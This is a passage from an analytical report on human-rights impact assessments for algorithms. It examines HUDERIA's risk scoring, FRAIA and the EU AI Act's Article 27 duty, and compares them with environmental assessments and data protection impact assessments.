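| People affected | 0.5 (up to 10,000) | 2 (over 1,000,000) |
| Likelihood | 1 (unlikely) | 4 (very likely) |

The risk score added up to 6 points for severity and up to 4 for likelihood. Severity combined the gravity of the harm with the number of people affected, and it had more weight because it is the predominant factor in human rights risk. A total of 5 or less was low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. This provisional total helped a team decide how thoroughly to consult people and manage the risks. The team considered reversibility later.

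For discrimination by the fraud model, the formula gives 4 points for likelihood and 1 for the number of people, since it counts everyone the system affects. Gravity is harder to score. If the team sees the damage to people's dignity and integrity as temporary, gravity scores 2 and the total is 7, which is high risk. If the team sees the damage as significant and lasting, gravity scores 3 and the total is 8, which is very high risk.

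Adding the scores also allows a minor harm to outrank a catastrophic one. A minor harm that is very likely to affect over a million people scores 7, while a catastrophic harm, a category that includes loss of life, scores only 5.5 if it is unlikely and affects up to 10,000 people. The institute did require experts and stakeholders to confirm that such a harm was unlikely. Scoring systems are easy to get wrong. The institute's own illustration rates a serious, likely harm to up to 10,000 people as high risk, although the formula gives 5.5, which is moderate.

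The Council of Europe's secretariat at first wanted a common standard. Its *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a uniform approach, and said the methodology would go in an appendix to the treaty. COBRA would have been a threshold test, with questions based on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

In a confidential, undated draft published by the organisation Statewatch, the Council of Europe still planned an annex to the treaty but now left the formula to the parties. The draft did set some minimum rules. It defined which uses could pose significant risk and stated that all potential harms "must be effectively addressed", even if some were dealt with first.

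HUDERIA did not become part of the treaty. The Council's Committee on AI adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, almost three months after the treaty opened for signature, and the Committee of Ministers approved it in February 2025. The ministers approved the COBRA resources, labelled A, B, C, E and F, on 25 February 2026. The Committee on AI considered a Resource D but left it out, though it did not rule out adding it later.

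In the final text, users may combine the variables with a calculation, a matrix, a set of rules or a purely qualitative judgement. The final text also gives probability more weight than the Turing proposal did, which left it out of decisions about which harms to tackle first, or made it secondary.

### The case for flexibility, and its cost

The secretariat's main argument for flexibility was that national authorities know their own political, social and technological circumstances best. A flexible method is also easier to combine with what organisations already use, such as the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. Any fixed formula involves debatable trade-offs, as the Turing scores do. The Alan Turing Institute itself warned that human rights risks cannot be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis.

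Two teams can use HUDERIA to assess the same system and reach different results. With the fraud model, one team might look at the overall error rate of 1.5%, note that the agency can repay the money, and rate the risk as moderate. Another might base its rating on the worst-affected group and advise against launch. HUDERIA permits both approaches. An organisation that wants to use a system has a reason to prefer the more lenient approach, and HUDERIA does not require an outsider to check its choice.

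This is a serious objection, but a formula would only partly answer it. The teams could still disagree about gravity, though a shared formula would show where they disagree. A team using HUDERIA can get much of the same benefit by choosing its rule for combining the variables before it sees the results, and by publishing all four ratings for each group. Governments can go further, since HUDERIA allows domestic law or policy to define the variables in more detail. A ministry could require all its agencies to rate scope by the worst-affected group.

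Some methods also fall between a formula and free choice. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advisory note for EU-funded researchers, sets out a method for assessing fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes what appears to be the same method. The method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. Teams therefore share a scale, and a good result on one right cannot cancel out a bad result on another.

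### Use so far

It is unclear how many organisations have used HUDERIA. The Council of Europe's public summary of the method, *HUDERIA*, mentions no pilots or completed assessments. The Dutch pilots provided evidence on how long the work takes and where teams get stuck, but the summary contains nothing comparable.

The guidance is also incomplete. In the April 2026 edition, the Council of Europe lists the resources on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities as due later that year, and it is not clear whether the responsible committee has adopted them since. Without them, a team has detailed questions for analysing its system but only general advice on whom to consult and how, and on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the organisation using the system. For now, a team could use the Danish Institute's guidance on consultation, and should set out the division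 of responsibility in its contract with the supplier.

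## Comparing the two tools with environmental and data protection assessment

Neither FRAIA nor HUDERIA is compulsory in itself, whereas environmental assessments and DPIAs are compulsory in many cases. The procedures for these assessments show what the law can add to a method.

### Environmental assessment

Environmental assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The European Community adopted a directive on environmental assessment in 1985. The European Union replaced it with *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), which it revised in 2014.

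The procedure starts with screening. Some projects always need an assessment, such as oil refineries, motorways and chicken farms above a certain size. For others, such as wind farms and ski lifts, the member state sets thresholds or an authority decides case by case. The authority normally has up to 90 days to decide and must publish its reasons, even if it finds that no assessment is necessary.

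The next step is scoping, when the developer can ask the authority what the report should cover and in how much detail. The developer then has competent experts prepare the report, which describes the project, its likely significant effects and the measures for avoiding, preventing, reducing or offsetting them. The report also describes the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, gives the main reasons for the developer's choice and includes a summary for non-specialists.

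The public can read the report and has at least 30 days to comment, while all options are still open. The authority also consults other public bodies. It then reaches its own conclusion about the effects and decides whether to approve the project, possibly with conditions and monitoring. It publishes the decision and explains how it dealt with the comments. People with a sufficient interest, including environmental organisations, can challenge the decision in court.

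The directive requires the authority to take the results into account, but not to refuse a harmful project. The authority may still approve, for example, a motorway through a wood if no other law forbids it.

### The DPIA

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. DATUREX's *Art. 35 GDPR*, a consultancy's annotated copy of the article, lists three cases that require a DPIA: systematic profiling with legal effects, large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records, and systematic monitoring of public areas.

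In a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the organisation describes the processing and its purposes, considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures to address those risks. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it also asks for the views of the people whose data it will use. It must review the DPIA when the risk changes but doesn't have to publish it.

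If a high risk remains despite these measures, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator before it starts the processing. A regulator that thinks the processing would break the law has up to eight weeks to give written advice, according to Prighter's *Article 36 Prior consultation*, which reproduces the UK version of the rule. A regulator that misses the deadline can still prohibit the processing, according to the GDPR's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Alston & Bird.

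This outside check has a gap, because the organisation itself decides whether a high risk remains. If it rates the remaining risk as medium, it does not have to show the DPIA to the regulator unless the regulator asks.

### The four procedures side by side

| | Environmental assessment (EU) | DPIA | FRAIA | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A list of projects, or screening | Likely high risk from processing personal data | Recommended for high-risk AI and other algorithms with a large impact | The organisation's own choice, unless national law requires it |
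| Who does it | The developer, using competent experts | The organisation responsible for the processing | A project team that includes a lawyer | A team of technical and non-technical members |
| What it covers | Health, nature, land, water, climate, heritage | Necessity, proportionality and risks to people | Fundamental rights, public values and other interests | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
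| Who has a say | The public and other authorities | The data protection officer and, where appropriate, the people affected | The team; outsiders are optional | The people affected, depending on the risk |
| What the public sees | The report, the decision and the reasons | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses to publish | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses to publish | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses to publish |
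| Who checks it | The authority, and a court if someone sues | The data protection officer, and the regulator if a high risk remains | The responsible official or politician | Nobody outside the organisation, unless national law provides for it |
| After a bad result | The authority can refuse or set conditions | The regulator can advise or prohibit | The team rethinks the plan and the official decides | The organisation should change or drop the system |
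| Follow-up | Monitoring, where appropriate | Review when the risk changes | Monitoring and agreed action points | Repeated reviews until retirement |

### What the newer tools share with the older ones

Like environmental screening, HUDERIA's triage limits the full procedure to cases that need it. But the project team does the triage and does not have to publish the result, whereas in environmental law an authority does the screening and publishes its reasons.

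Screening also gives developers a reason to split a large project into parts that each look harmless. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of EU court rulings, has a separate heading for this problem. A public body could do the same with software, for example by assessing the model that selects claimants separately from the one that suspends their payments. Gerards and colleagues guard against this to some extent in FRAIA. A team answers Part 2 for each algorithm but discusses the purpose, use and effect on rights for the system as a whole.

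All four procedures allow for alternatives, but in different ways. In an environmental assessment, the developer has to describe the alternatives it studied but does not have to choose the least harmful one. FRAIA applies a stricter rule, which comes from the proportionality test. If a less intrusive method works equally well, the algorithm should not be used, because the interference is then unnecessary.

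HUDERIA's mitigation hierarchy differs from the environmental one in its last step. A developer who fells a wood may be able to offset the loss by planting another. Harm to people's rights can't be offset this way, because helping one benefit claimant does nothing for another whose payment an agency wrongly stopped. HUDERIA therefore has the organisation restore or compensate the people it harmed.

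### What they left out

Neither FRAIA nor HUDERIA makes publication compulsory, provides for an outside reviewer or gives people a right to challenge the assessment in court. These safeguards depend on one another. Residents can dispute a report only if they can read it, and an authority has more reason to read it carefully if a judge may later read it too.

People can still go to court over the algorithm itself. In 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private life. But claimants usually bring such a case after the system has been introduced, and they may have no assessment to draw on.

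Another environmental rule would suit public bodies that assess their own algorithms. When the authority that decides on a project is also its developer, the directive requires an appropriate separation between the two roles. A municipality using FRAIA could apply this rule by giving the decision on the team's advice to an official who is outside the project and not responsible for its budget or deadline.

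### The Article 27 assessment

The EU AI Act will make a rights assessment compulsory for some organisations. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most types of high-risk AI on the Act's list, though not AI for critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to select job applicants does not have to carry out the assessment, even though the Act treats such systems as high-risk.

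The organisation has to complete the assessment before it first uses the system. FRAIA covers all six of the required contents:

| Required by Article 27 | Where a FRAIA team deals with it |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the organisation will use the system | Question 3.1.1 |
| How long and how often it will use it | Questions 3.1.2 and 3.1.3 |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Section 3.5 |
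| The specific risks of harm to them | Question 2.4.3 on errors, and Part 4 |
| Human oversight | Section 3.2 |
| What happens if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Section 1.4, Part 3 and the closing part |

FRAIA also goes further than Article 27, which does not require organisations to consider alternatives or test proportionality. Under Article 27, an organisation could describe a serious risk accurately, explain its complaints procedure and go ahead. Other law may still forbid the use, but the assessment would not necessarily show the team that. The article's six items also omit consultation, which appears only in the Act's preamble as something organisations could do where appropriate.

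After the assessment, the organisation must notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises AI products) of the results and submit a completed template from the EU's AI Office. A finished FRAIA does not replace this step. The authority does not have to approve the results before the system goes into use. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database of high-risk AI, which is public except for areas such as policing and migration. This discloses more than a DPIA requires, but far less than a published environmental report.

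If a case is similar to an earlier one, the organisation may rely on a previous assessment or on one by the system's supplier. This saves work, but a supplier in another country may know little about the people a Dutch municipality serves. If any of the six items changes while the system is in use, the organisation has to update the information.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the Article 27 duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The comparison with environmental assessment particularly supports the second criticism.

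### The link to the DPIA, and the delay

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 27 in July 2026. Under the old text, the rights assessment had to "complement" an existing DPIA. Now an organisation that has already met a requirement through its DPIA may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the rights assessment.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) but warns that cross-references could narrow the assessment to data protection. The wording reduces this risk somewhat, since it allows a reference only where the DPIA already meets the requirement. If the DPIA covers data security and retention but not discrimination, the organisation still has to assess discrimination. Whether this works will depend on the template and on whether the authorities follow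 up the references.

The amendment also postponed the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep an old credit-scoring system without ever doing an Article 27 assessment, while a welfare agency could wait until August 2030 to do one.

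Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. This lets an outsider with relevant expertise see an assessment, though usually only after the organisation has started using the system.

### The Commission's guidance note

The European Commission's research department published a method for rights assessments in May 2026, in an advisory note by Mantelero for EU-funded researchers. The note is not official EU guidance, although Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act. His article *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) traced the origins of the duty to carry out these assessments and proposed elements of a template.

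The researcher rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high and does not average the ratings. According to Rijo, each rating reflects how likely and how grave the harm is, how many people are at risk and how hard the damage would be to reverse.

Averaging risk levels can hide a serious risk. Suppose a hiring tool poses a low risk to privacy, a low risk to freedom of expression and a very high risk of discrimination. If the four levels were numbered from 1 to 4, the average would be 2, or medium. That result would not reflect the harm to applicants whom the tool rejects because of their origin.

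Mantelero's argument for separate ratings draws on experience with DPIAs. Although a DPIA should by law consider rights other than data protection, he argues that assessors pay little attention to them and justify their conclusions in data protection terms, which hides the reasoning about the other rights. Requiring a separate rating for non-discrimination makes it harder for a team to justify its conclusion by data security alone.

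The note also gives ethics reviewers their own checklist, and they should ask for an assessment if a research proposal needs one and does not include it. However, the method leaves a team to judge how the separate ratings affect the final decision. The note's content also predates the Omnibus. Rijo points out that the note's online sources were consulted between January and May 2024, and that it does not mention the new dates.

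### Whether the older assessments change decisions

A procedure with strict rules can still make little difference. To measure the effect of environmental assessment, researchers would need to compare projects as first proposed with projects as approved, and work out which changes the assessment caused. Counting refusals is not enough, because a developer who expects an assessment may move a road away from a nature reserve before applying.

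The information that EU governments have to report does not show whether environmental assessments change projects. Under the directive, they tell the Commission every six years, where they have the data, how many assessments took place, for what types of project, how long they took on average and roughly what they cost.

Mantelero's criticism of DPIAs concerns only what assessors write and doesn't cover what organisations do afterwards. The Dutch consultants who found privacy assessments better than FRAIAs from the same organisations also judged only the documents, including just six privacy assessments.

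The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed suppliers and users of high-risk AI, as well as experts, for a 2025 report. It found that many people in the field do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to rights systematically. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn this, but they cannot show how often an assessment stops or improves a system. The case for adding safeguards from environmental assessment to FRAIA and HUDERIA therefore rests mainly on how those safeguards should work, and only weakly on measured results.

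### Self-assessment and box-ticking

An organisation that assesses its own algorithm has an obvious reason to find it acceptable. Gerards and colleagues tell teams that FRAIA is not a tick-list, and ECNL and DIHR call the temptation to treat an Article 27 assessment as one "inherently dangerous". These warnings will do little to stop a team with a deadline from treating the assessment that way.

Defenders of self-assessment usually point out that the people who build and use a system know it best, and that an outsider would depend on them for information anyway. A motorway developer writes its own environmental report for the same reason, but it knows that an authority with the power to refuse the project and residents who oppose the road will read the report. The main weakness of FRAIA and HUDERIA is that their assessments lack such readers, who would make self-assessment much less of a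 problem.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or seek help from someone who has it. It also calls for transparency, effective remedies and stakeholder involvement throughout. An organisation can do most of this without waiting for the law to require it. It can publish the assessment, leaving out details that would help fraudsters, and ask a critical outsider to comment before the decision.

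### Weighing rights like costs

Some critics object to weighing rights at all. They argue that a right is supposed to protect people even when harming them would be convenient for everyone else, so it should not be weighed against efficiency and cost savings.

Some rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, and no benefit can justify breaching them. But human rights law allows governments to limit many other rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, if they have a legal basis and a good enough reason. A tax authority, for example, could not work without interfering with privacy. Courts assess such limits with a proportionality test. Unlike in a cost-benefit calculation, an algorithm must pass every step of this test, so a large saving cannot justify using one that doesn't work or that the authority could replace with something less intrusive.

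The objection is stronger against the final step, where a team does have to compare the benefits with the harm. In version 2 of FRAIA, this step combines rights, costs and efficiency, and in HUDERIA a team considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks without a fixed rule. Separate ratings for each right at least let the decision-maker see what is at stake. A team should also first establish whether any absolute right or specific legal prohibition applies, because if one does, no weighing is needed.

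### Whether a voluntary tool changes anything

The organisations most likely to harm people may also be the least likely to choose an assessment. But supporters of FRAIA can point to its spread. According to Muis's 2024 presentation *FRAIA*, more than 20 Dutch government organisations had made it standard for their medium- and high-risk algorithms, and it was also used in Norway, Finland, Austria and Italy.

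These figures show that organisations will adopt a voluntary tool, but not that using the tool changes what they do. Muis, who co-wrote FRAIA, describes two assessments from the legal field, one of a tool that matches people seeking legal aid with lawyers and mediators, and one of a tool that helps paralegals prepare cases for a judge. Both ended in a finding of "low risk". That may well have been right, since people could still seek legal aid in other ways and staff kept a major role in preparing cases. But neither example shows what happens when an assessment goes against an organisation's plans.

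A legal duty would cover organisations that never carry out assessments voluntarily. It would not by itself improve the assessments, and Article 27 leaves out some of the most demanding parts of FRAIA. Until the duty applies, a public body can make its voluntary assessment harder to ignore by requiring one before any algorithm goes into use and writing that requirement into its supplier contracts. This matters most for systems already in operation, which may otherwise run until August 2030 without any assessment of their effects on rights beyond a DPIA.
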